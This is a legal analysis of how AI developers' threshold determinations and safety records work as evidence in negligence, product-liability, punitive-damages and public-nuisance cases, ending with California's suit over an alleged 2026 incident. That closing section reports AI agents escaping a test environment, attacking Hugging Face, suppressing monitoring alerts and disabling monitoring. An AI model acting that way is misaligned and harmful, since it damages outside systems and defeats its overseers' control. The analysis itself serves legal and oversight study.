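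The protection does not cover measures that a company took before the injury, even if it took them after designing the product, according to the North Dakota Courts, whose state rule follows the federal one. Suppose the company releases M in April, a criminal uses it against a bank in May, the company adds a filter in June, and the attack on the hospital comes in August. The bank cannot use the June filter to prove negligence, but the hospital can, because its injury came after the filter.

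California's rule, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, refers only to negligence and culpable conduct. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims. If the hospital sued in state court and claimed that M was a defective product, it might be able to use the August filter as evidence on that claim, with jurors instructed to ignore it when considering negligence.

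A threshold determination that the company revisits after an accident is harder to classify. Suppose M's safety group retests the model, records that it was already at Critical on the day of the attack, and cuts off outside access. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* treats changes in company rules as remedial measures, but generally not reviews or studies after an accident. Under that distinction, M's opponent could not use the access cutoff to prove fault, but the jury might well hear the new finding.

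The company could reasonably counter that the new finding was the first step in preventing another attack, because its framework requires safeguards once it records a crossing. The hospital would reply that the finding only describes what M could do in August, and that only the restrictions changed anything. The hospital's reply seems closer to the usual distinction, though a judge could see it either way. If the company lowered its definition of Critical so that more models would qualify, that would look much more like a change in a company rule. If it raised the definition after the attack, Rule 407 would not help, because a looser rule would not have made the attack less likely.

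Recording a new finding and the resulting changes in separate documents is therefore sensible. Rule 407 limits what the jury sees but not what the hospital can demand in discovery, so the company should expect the hospital's lawyers to read both documents.

### Reports by outside evaluators

Developers often hire outside specialists to test a model, as OpenAI did with SecureBio for ChatGPT agent. The hospital can demand an evaluator's report from M's company or subpoena the evaluator directly. A confidentiality clause in the evaluator's contract does not make the report privileged, although a judge may order the hospital to keep it private. The evaluator may also have drafts from before the company commented, and the hospital could easily find a softened conclusion by comparing the versions.

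The report is not the company's own statement, so the hospital needs another way past the hearsay rule, such as adoption. Rule 801 allows this when a party has shown that it believes the statement, and the notes give the example of a party vouching for someone as reliable and knowledgeable. If M's company cites the evaluator's result in its system card as support for its determination, it has probably adopted at least that result. Printing the result and explaining why the company disagrees would not be adoption.

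Federal courts also admit records that an organization makes as a regular part of its work, unless something suggests that they are unreliable. This exception, reproduced in *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, covers opinions, while California's version refers only to acts, conditions and events. A log showing that M bypassed a firewall on 2 April easily fits California's version, but the evaluator's view that M is "dangerously capable" does not. The hospital's safest choice is to have the evaluator testify, which also lets the company challenge the evaluator's methods in front of the jury.

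An automated score is not hearsay, because the program that grades the attacks is not a person making a statement, but nobody can cross-examine the program either. In December 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, was taking public comment on a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. The proposal would hold some machine output to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert testifies about it. Under such a rule, a score for M would be a weaker exhibit without a tester who could explain it.

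### Four documents about model M

Suppose M's company had four documents on file when the criminal attacked the hospital. The company wrote in its public system card that M had reached High and that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. The safety group's internal memo to the chief executive, copied to the company's lawyer, recorded the same finding and one member's objection that the filter for network attacks was unfinished. In a chat message on release day, an engineer told a colleague that the filter "misses half of what I throw at it". An outside evaluator had reported getting past the safeguards in six of twenty attempts.

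| Document | How the hospital gets it | How it gets past the hearsay rule | The company's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | It is already public | The company's own statement | Have the jury read the passage on safeguards too |
| Internal memo | Discovery; the company may black out any request for legal advice | The company's own statement, though the objection may need separate treatment | Explain why the group overruled the objection |
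| Chat message | Discovery, if the message still exists | An employee's statement in federal court; in California, probably only as a warning | The engineer was exaggerating, or used tests unlike the real attack |
| Evaluator's report | A demand to the company or a subpoena to the evaluator | Adoption, business record, warning or live testimony | The report is not the company's statement, and its tests were unrealistic |

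The system card is the easiest to admit and probably the least damaging, because the company wrote it for the public and paired the finding with the safeguards. The memo is more useful to the hospital because the objection reached the chief executive before release and concerns the filter that should have stopped the criminal. The company might argue that one member's dissent is not its view, but the dissent still proves that the group heard the warning.

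Federal and California courts could treat the chat message differently. A federal judge would probably let the hospital use it as proof that the filter was poor, since testing filters was part of the engineer's job. In a California court, the company could object that the engineer had no authority to speak for it. The hospital might then offer the message only to show that the company had been warned, but a private remark to one colleague is weak evidence that the company's leaders knew anything. The hospital would do better to question the engineer under oath. If the engineer testified that the filter worked well, section 1235 of the Evidence Code would let the jury treat the message as proof that it did not.

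The value of the evaluator's report as evidence depends heavily on how the company used it. If the system card cited the evaluator as independent confirmation that the safeguards were sound, the company would struggle to argue that the full report was unreliable, and the six successful attempts would contradict what it had told the public. If nobody at the company had read the report before release, the hospital could not use it to prove what the company knew, and would instead ask the executives why they had paid for a test and released M without looking at the result.

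## What the determination proves in an injury suit

Suppose the hospital sues M's company for negligence in a California court, and the judge lets the jury see the signed finding that M had reached High in cybersecurity. The finding is good evidence of what the company knew, but much weaker evidence that M caused this attack.

### Duty toward a stranger

The hospital never bought anything from M's company, so the company will argue that it owed the hospital no duty of care. A judge decides whether it did. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only after weighing factors that the state Supreme Court listed in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

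California courts usually do not require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but that rule does not help a defendant who created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who found its traveling disc jockey first. Two teenagers racing after the disc jockey forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although the teenagers had done the reckless driving. The hospital would argue that M's company likewise created the danger by giving a dangerous person the means and the opportunity.

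The company would compare itself to a gun maker. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, because the connection between maker and victim was too remote. The comparison is imperfect because a gun maker loses control of a pistol after selling it, while M's company runs M on its own computers, can read the requests and can close a customer's account.

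California judges decide duty for whole categories of conduct, so the determination matters less here than one might expect. The judge would ask whether developers that sell access to models with strong hacking abilities owe a duty of care to people attacked using those models. Every developer's published framework is relevant to that question, including those of companies that have never found a model to be High. M's company could not have avoided a duty by declining to make the determination.

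The determination also cannot help a plaintiff recover purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas well recover lost income under negligence law when they had suffered no injury or property damage. That rule would not bar claims by patients hurt by late treatment, but to avoid it the hospital would have to persuade the judge that its wrecked systems count as damaged property.

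### Foreseeability

The finding helps the hospital most in proving foreseeability. Developers define High in cybersecurity by what attackers could do with the model, so a company that records a High finding has specifically considered criminal misuse. The hospital does not have to show that the company foresaw this particular criminal or target. Hedged wording would be nearly as useful to the hospital, since the company would still have seen the danger as a real possibility.

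The company's best reply is still that a broad capability label has little bearing on one particular attack, so the hospital should rely more on the test report than on the label. If testers had M break into a simulated office network running outdated software, and the criminal did the same to the hospital's network, the company would have little left to argue. If every test concerned browser flaws, the label alone would be weak evidence that the company foresaw an attack with stolen passwords.

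A finding that M had not reached High would help the company in the same way, provided the tests were sound. It would show that the company had tested M for the ability and reasonably believed that M lacked it.

### Breach and the cost of a safeguard

The comparison between a precaution's cost and the expected harm comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a safeguard for M costs $20 million. If M is dangerous, the safeguard would cut the chance of a successful $1 billion attack from 5% to 1%, for an expected gain of $40 million (4% of $1 billion). If M is not dangerous, the safeguard achieves nothing. The expected gain therefore depends on how strongly the company believes that M is dangerous.

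| Company's belief that M is dangerous | Expected gain from the safeguard | Cost | How skipping it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, before testing is complete | $8 million | $20 million | Reasonable |
| 50% | $20 million | $20 million | Borderline |
| 80%, after a finding that the company thinks may be mistaken | $32 million | $20 million | Negligent |
| 100%, after a finding that it fully trusts | $40 million | $20 million | Negligent |

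The determination makes the safeguard worth buying when it wasn't before, even though M stays the same. This holds even if the company is only 80% confident in the finding.

On the same numbers, a company at 20% cannot safely stop testing. If a further test would settle the matter, there is a 20% chance that it would reveal a dangerous model, and the company would then buy a $20 million safeguard worth $40 million. A 20% chance of that $20 million net gain makes the test worth up to $4 million. The company could therefore be negligent for refusing to spend $1 million on the test, even though skipping the safeguard looked reasonable given what it knew.

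The calculation can also favor the company. Hospitals and banks use models like M to find and repair their own security weaknesses. If the safeguard would block much of that work and cost those customers another $25 million, its total cost would be $45 million, and the company could defend skipping it even after the determination. The company would then need to show that it had looked for a cheaper measure, such as checking the identity of customers who ask for hacking help.

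A determination followed by proportionate safeguards is evidence of care. Suppose the company found that M was High, spent the $20 million and then released the model. That leaves a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, an expected loss of $10 million. Under this test, the company would not have to spend another $15 million to remove that risk, but it would have to spend another $2 million. If the attack on the hospital fell within the remaining risk, the company could show the jury its finding to explain why it had spent so much on safeguards.

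In the earlier example, the company released M after a member of the safety group objected that the network-attack filter was unfinished. The finding and the objection together are far more damaging than either alone, because the finding shows that the company knew it needed a filter and the objection shows that it knew the filter was not ready.

Jurors may also resist this kind of arithmetic. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done and gives them no formula. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reviewed cases in which American carmakers weighed the cost of a safety feature against the injuries it would prevent, and juries often punished them heavily. One reason is hindsight. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that the injured plaintiff "presents himself as a person, not a probability". Jurors compare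 a dead or injured person with a part that cost a few dollars, and do not see the millions of cars that never had an accident.

The carmakers had made their position worse by valuing each death at the typical court award to the family, which mostly replaces lost income. The U.S. Department of Transportation used $9.1 million per life at the time, based on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If M's company includes patients' deaths in its calculation, it should use this kind of figure. Even so, Viscusi found in experiments with mock jurors that a sound analysis would not reliably protect a company from punitive damages.

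### Whether the framework sets the standard of care

The hospital could argue, without doing the arithmetic, that M's company had itself decided what care required when it promised in its framework to have a working filter for any High model. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be used as evidence of what reasonable care required. Such rules do not settle the question, because a company may promise more than the law demands. M's company could tell the jury that the filter was an extra precaution and that its identity checks were enough.

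This defense would be weak if the company had published the promise as the condition for releasing a High model. It would be stronger if the broken promise was procedural. Delivering a safety report two weeks late, for example, would be little evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care against the attack.

Keeping the promise would not settle the matter for the company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked radios on which their crews would have heard storm warnings, although most tugs had none. AI developers as a whole could similarly promise too little. Other developers' frameworks would also matter. If three of M's competitors required a filter at a similar level of ability, the hospital would offer that as evidence that the filter was feasible and normal.

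In a 2024 RAND primer, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warned that developers may greatly increase their liability if they do not follow the industry's leading safety practices, such as thorough testing and strong safeguards against misuse. They were unsure how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and expected states to differ.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was more doubtful about negligence in a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He argued that plaintiffs would often struggle to name a specific precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He preferred strict liability for developing such systems, along with punitive damages meant to account for possible disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

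Frameworks partly resolve Weil's worry about negligence, because a plaintiff can point to any safeguard that the developer listed as necessary at High but did not implement. The worry remains serious when no framework describes the danger, or when a developer kept every promise and still caused a disaster.

### Breaking SB 53 as proof of negligence

The hospital has a more ambitious argument available. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat the violation of a safety law as carelessness, so the plaintiff does not have to prove separately what a reasonable company would have done. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code makes this a presumption when four conditions hold:

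- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused the death, injury or property damage.
- The harm came from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent.
- The victim belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

A framework is a company document, so breaking it would not normally meet the first condition. SB 53 changes that for large developers by requiring them to comply with the frameworks they publish under the Act. The hospital would therefore plead a violation of SB 53 and use the framework to show what the statute required. It could do so even though only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalties, because the presumption supports an ordinary negligence claim and does not create a new right to sue.

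Whether the second condition is met depends on which violation the hospital alleges. A false statement in the system card did not help the criminal get into the network, but a missing filter may have. The third condition is the hardest to meet. The $20 million attack on the hospital was far smaller than the catastrophes the Act describes, so M's company would argue that the Legislature was not trying to prevent ordinary cybercrime. The hospital could answer that a filter required at High prevents small attacks as well as large ones, but a judge would probably side with the company. The hospital's argument would be much stronger if the same criminal had shut down forty hospitals and dozens of patients had died.

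Even then, the company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had done what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. This would be the best opportunity for a developer that misread an unclear framework, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, to explain its mistake.

The hospital might also claim negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a task that protects others can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or if people relied on the task being done. M's company undertook to block hacking requests. But a half-working filter is probably safer than none, so it is hard to argue that the company increased the danger. Reliance would require evidence that few hospitals will have, such as a memo showing that the hospital's security chief postponed buying new defenses because the system card described M's filter as effective.

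### Causation when a criminal intervenes

The company will say that a criminal caused the harm, but a third person's crime generally does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A filter against network attacks exists only because criminals may attempt them, so if the company was negligent for leaving the filter unfinished, it can hardly call the attack an unexpected intervention. Its own framework also shows that it expected such attempts.

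The hospital must still connect the company's carelessness to the damage. In California, the test is whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The determination offers little help, since it describes what M can do in tests. The company's logs of the criminal's requests are better evidence. The hospital has a direct link if the logs show that M wrote a program investigators later found on its servers, but not if they show that the criminal asked M to explain a manual anyone can download.

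The hospital must also show what a finished filter would have changed. Suppose it would have blocked nine out of ten harmful requests, and the criminal needed only one answer and was willing to try thirty times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of the filter blocking all thirty would be about 4% (0.9^30). The company could argue that he would almost certainly have got through. The hospital would reply that a real attack needs many answers, and that a reasonable company would have closed his account after a few blocked requests. On those facts, the lack of a rule for closing such accounts would be a better basis for the claim than the lack of a finished filter.

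Other models pose a similar problem. If a competitor offered an equally capable model without a filter, the criminal could have switched to it in minutes, and M's company could argue that its carelessness made no difference. A High finding can undermine this defense, because a company that defines High as OpenAI does has recorded that M offered attackers something they lacked. The company could still show that competitors had caught up between the finding and the attack, or that this criminal was skilled enough not to need help. Evidence of what other models could do, and when, would be valuable to both sides.

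Causation matters a great deal because of how California divides damages among defendants. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, each defendant is responsible only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, but defendants can be jointly responsible for all economic loss. If a jury put 90% of the blame on the criminal and 10% on M's company, and the criminal had no money, the company could owe the hospital's entire economic loss.

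### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

Section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages when a plaintiff proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* notes. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knowingly allowed it.

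The best-known example of internal safety records leading to punitive damages is the case over the Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s, though people often describe the wrong record. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway in May 1972, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns over his whole body.

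Ford had tested prototypes before selling the car and learned that the tank could rupture in a rear impact at about 20 miles per hour. Managers passed the results up to the executives who approved production. At an April 1971 meeting, engineers presented a report recommending that Ford wait until 1976, rather than 1974, to add protective shields or liners to the fuel tanks in all its cars, which would save $20.9 million. The parts cost $4 to $8 per car. Harley Copp, who ran the crash tests, testified that senior management went ahead knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that cheap fixes existed.

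The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made him choose between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial, and the appeals court upheld the lower figure. It found substantial evidence that Ford had shown "conscious disregard" of the probability that people would be hurt.

The Pinto became famous because of a different document, an internal Ford cost-benefit study. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because the study, which put a dollar value on human life, found the changes unprofitable. According to the figures reproduced in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), Ford estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths by fire, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each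 death at $200,000 and each injury at $67,000, and put the total benefit at $49.5 million. Making the change to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would cost $137 million.

Ford's study concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not rear collisions like the one in Grimshaw. Ford prepared it in response to a proposed federal safety rule, and it covered far more vehicles than the two million or so Pintos on the road. Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs nevertheless used it in court to portray Ford as callous. The appeals court criticized Ford for weighing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but it based its finding of malice on the crash tests, the executives' knowledge of them and the decision to delay repairs.

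Ford's test results hurt it in court because managers knew about them and sold the car unchanged. If a developer reached a High finding and then made a serious effort to protect people, the finding would be poor evidence of conscious disregard, even if the effort failed. If the developer instead released the model without explanation, its conduct would closely resemble Ford's.

Grimshaw's lawyers also had to use testimony and inference to prove that the results had reached Ford's senior management. This may be easy to prove at an AI company, because the framework requires the safety group to send its recommendation to named leaders. The record of who accepted the recommendation could by itself satisfy section 3294's requirement about officers and managing agents.

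The hospital would face a higher standard of proof than Grimshaw did. Section 3294 has required clear and convincing evidence of malice since 1987. Grimshaw's trial judge refused to tell the jury to apply that standard, and the appeals court upheld the refusal.

Ford also argued that the award was far larger than the fines it could have faced for breaking safety laws. The California Court of Appeal replied that punitive damages were necessary because those fines were so small. M's company could expect the same answer if it pointed to SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Federal constitutional limits would help it more, because the U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be lawful. If the compensation were $20 million, that would still allow up to $180 million in punitive damages.

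A finding that M could harm thousands of people would also raise a question about the amount of punitive damages. In *Buell-Wilson* (2008), a later case against Ford, the California Court of Appeal applied a Supreme Court ruling that a jury may consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for that harm. The hospital could use the finding to argue that releasing M was reckless, but could not ask for money on behalf of other possible victims.

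Many plaintiffs can also use the same document. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), a Georgia case about a girl killed in a Ford Mustang II, the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. The court cited a Ford memo recommending that the company delay safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million, and the figure and dates match the report in *Grimshaw*. Every later victim who could find a determination about M could use it too, and the hospital's lawyers would already have done much of the work of finding it.

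Ford had more success in a Texas case over a seat-belt part, where an appeals court overturned a punitive award because federal regulators had found similar parts acceptable. M's company would benefit in the same way if government testers had examined M before release and considered its safeguards adequate.

### How current complaints plead knowledge

The injury suits now pending against OpenAI mostly concern conversations with ChatGPT, which the company's framework does not track as a severe danger. The plaintiffs still need to show what the company knew, and their complaints indicate how lawyers would use a determination.

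The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Altman raced to win the AI market "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The state wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", and alleges that he himself chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The state is trying to connect the company's knowledge to a named decision-maker, as Grimshaw's lawyers did with Ford's vice presidents.

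Much of the alleged knowledge comes from public sources. Florida argues that OpenAI must know that children under 13 use ChatGPT because the press has reported it so widely. It also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. The post shows he had thought about catastrophe, but it is almost no evidence of whether a chatbot released years later would endanger a teenager. A finding about a particular model, recorded on a known date, would be far more relevant to a claim about that model.

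Florida also describes several private suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued in May 2026, alleging that the gunman asked ChatGPT about gun handling and when the student union was busiest. The plaintiffs in these cases can cite the users' messages, which OpenAI's systems stored, but a court may not treat a stored message as something the company knew.

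Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt. His complaint, brought by lawyers at Tech Justice Law, alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. It includes claims of strict product liability, negligence and negligent undertaking, and alleges that OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that people with mental illness were especially likely to become attached to the chatbot. Showing that OpenAI should have understood this is enough for negligence, while punitive damages would require something closer to actual understanding.

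To show actual knowledge, the complaint relies on people who worked at OpenAI. It alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. It quotes safety researchers' warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and an employee's remark that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. The Washington Post published that remark in 2024, in an article about OpenAI's tests for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons.

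Those tests had nothing to do with delusions or suicide, so OpenAI can fairly say that even a perfect bioweapons evaluation would not have protected Lines. His lawyers use the rushed testing to suggest that OpenAI was careless about safety. The California Court of Appeal allowed similar evidence in Grimshaw, where the jury heard that Ford had forced Copp out for speaking up about safety. Developers can therefore expect plaintiffs to use threshold testing in cases about other kinds of harm, with the judge deciding how much of it is relevant. No court has yet decided whether the allegations against OpenAI are true.

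### Product liability in California and Europe

A plaintiff who claims that a product was defective does not need to prove that the maker was careless, so what the maker knew matters less. In the *Grimshaw* trial, Lilly Gray's family won $559,680 on strict liability alone, but Grimshaw's lawyers could win punitive damages only by proving what Ford's managers knew.

In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Both buyers and bystanders can sue. The High finding would be evidence of the danger, but many customers pay for the model's ability to find security flaws, so the hospital would have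 a stronger case if it argued that the missing filter was the defect.

A claim that the company failed to warn people does depend on what it knew or could have known, so the finding would help the plaintiff. M's company could answer that it had published the finding in its system card. But a public warning about M's hacking ability is of limited use to a hospital that never chose to use M, so this claim fits the example poorly.

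The hospital would first have to persuade the judge that M is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. M's company would argue that M gave the criminal information, and courts have usually been reluctant to treat information as a product.

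The European Union has settled more of this by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes information as such. If M's company released M in April 2026, the old rules would cover it, but a later model or a substantial update could fall under the new ones.

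Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so a patient injured by delayed treatment could sue but the hospital could not. She would have to show that M was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. It is uncertain whether a model that did what a criminal asked is defective toward a stranger. Her best argument is that the criminal exploited a weakness in M's safeguards, because the directive treats a product's security as part of its safety. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim.

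The directive helps her prove this in two ways. First, if she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. This matters because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. The signed determination and the test report would be obvious requests.

Courts must also presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, for whatever reason, or if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements in EU or national law meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Breaking a framework published under SB 53 would not trigger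 the presumption about safety requirements, because SB 53 is not European law, but she could still use the framework as evidence.

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product, although member states may limit this defense. A company that had recorded before release that M was High and that its filter did not work could not credibly use this defense.

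| | Negligence in California | Strict product liability in California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue over the attack | The hospital and injured patients | The hospital and injured patients, if M is a product | Injured patients |
| What the determination adds | Knowledge of the danger, and a reason to buy safeguards | Evidence of the danger that the company must justify | Evidence of the danger; withholding it leads to a presumption of defect |
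| Company's best answer | Its safeguards were proportionate, or would have made no difference | M's benefits outweigh its dangers, or M supplied only information | M met the safety people could expect, or did not cause the injury |
| Punitive damages | Yes, with clear and convincing proof of malice | Yes, with the same proof | Not under the directive |

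## Suits by governments and public-interest groups

The hospital can sue M's company because it suffered a loss. A state attorney general can also sue because a company's conduct endangers the public, and some private groups are trying to do the same. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, and California sued OpenAI there on 16 November. In both cases, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of going ahead despite knowing the danger.

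### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. On 11 July, AI agents running on these models got out and began attacking Hugging Face. International Business Times UK reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

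OpenAI has not fully identified the models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the company described a combination that included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model".

### What California alleges

The state's 31-page complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 defendants whom the state may identify later. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it interferes with the public's use of computers and networks, and this harm outweighs any social value of such testing.

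The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". For this allegation to hold, OpenAI had to know both what the models could do and that the environment might not contain them. A threshold determination is evidence only of the first, because a company can record that a model is highly capable at hacking and still reasonably believe that it cannot reach the internet.

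On the environment, the state relies on the signs of escape that OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing after seeing evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

The state also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing protections from models while testing them. OpenAI's capability tests depend on removing these protections, but doing so also means OpenAI knew that the version in its laboratory was more dangerous than the one it sold and needed stronger containment.

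According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still helps the state because OpenAI can hardly dispute its own count. How much it proves about July depends on when each incident happened and when OpenAI noticed it.

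The two sides also disagree about documents. Bonta's office served investigative subpoenas on OpenAI in the autumn. The state alleges that it received only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is right, the state sued without seeing the company's internal determinations. It makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts a plaintiff expects to prove later. The state can also demand the files through discovery. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, which could include OpenAI's staff.

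California is seeking a court order that would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, Engadget reports. The state is also asking for profits, penalties and the return of any money OpenAI gained unlawfully.

OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out, and also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI needs no court order, but they do not address the allegation about what it knew in July.

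The complaint's first page and opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53 or any level in the *Preparedness Framework*, and neither do news reports on the rest of the complaint. The "internal policies" that OpenAI allegedly broke might include its framework, in which case the state could use the framework without bringing a separate SB 53 claim.

A business can violate the UCL by making a statement that is likely to deceive the public, even if it sincerely believed the statement, while SB 53 exempts false statements that were honest and reasonable. The state therefore does not have to prove what OpenAI knew for its UCL claim about the company's assurances. Knowledge matters more to the nuisance claim and to the size of any penalty.

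### What OpenAI had determined before 11 July

Records from before the attack can show what OpenAI knew when it ran the test. Later records can show what the models could do, but not that OpenAI knew it at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI recorded or disclosed | What it shows about OpenAI's knowledge on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A framework that defined High and Critical hacking ability and called for safeguards when staff use a High model on a large scale | OpenAI understood the danger in general |
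| 5 February 2026 | It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, and called after-the-fact monitoring inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use | OpenAI took an earlier model's hacking ability seriously and knew the limits of one kind of monitoring |
| **11 July 2026** | **The attack on Hugging Face begins** | |
| 21 July | It announced the attack | Nothing directly |
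| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical | Nothing directly |
| 26 August | It called the attack a "warning shot" | If anything, that OpenAI had not expected it |
| 1 September | It believed that Astra met the Critical level | Nothing directly |
| Early October | It reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | Nothing, unless OpenAI discovered this before the attack |
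| Early November | It published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise | Nothing, unless earlier drafts or results exist |
| By 16 November | It told the state of more than 80 losses of control | Depends on when OpenAI learned of each one |

There is little public evidence from before the attack. The GPT-5.3-Codex determination was only precautionary and concerned an older model. The state can still argue that OpenAI expected newer models to be at least as good at hacking, and that a company that took precautions in February had no excuse for weak containment in July.

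OpenAI's decision to place GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical could help the state more than anything OpenAI wrote about Astra, if OpenAI made that decision before 11 July. The state would then have a finding about one of the models in the attack, recorded by people who had just studied its hacking ability.

If Astra, or an early version of it, was the unnamed pre-release model, the August and September findings suggest that OpenAI was testing a model of Critical ability in July. OpenAI could answer that it reached this conclusion weeks later, partly because of what happened. Internal test scores dated before 11 July would defeat that answer.

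The state also alleges that OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI noticed at the time, it knew before the attack that its agents could get out. If it found the June intrusion only when it looked back after the attack, the state can show that warning signs existed, but not that OpenAI had seen them.

Florida's September filing, quoted in the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, describes several dozen hacks that happened "all without the Defendants' knowledge". Florida meant this as criticism of OpenAI's monitoring, but it also helps OpenAI answer the accusation that it knowingly endangered the public.

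The later records do help the state obtain a court order, because the judge will ask whether the danger is likely to continue. OpenAI now knows that its agents can escape and interfere with monitoring. If it resumed testing them under similar conditions, it could no longer claim that it didn't know about these risks.

### Public nuisance and actual knowledge

In California, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. OpenAI can argue that Hugging Face is one company, not the public. The state can answer that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases and websites that many people depend on, and that any system connected to the internet could be attacked next.

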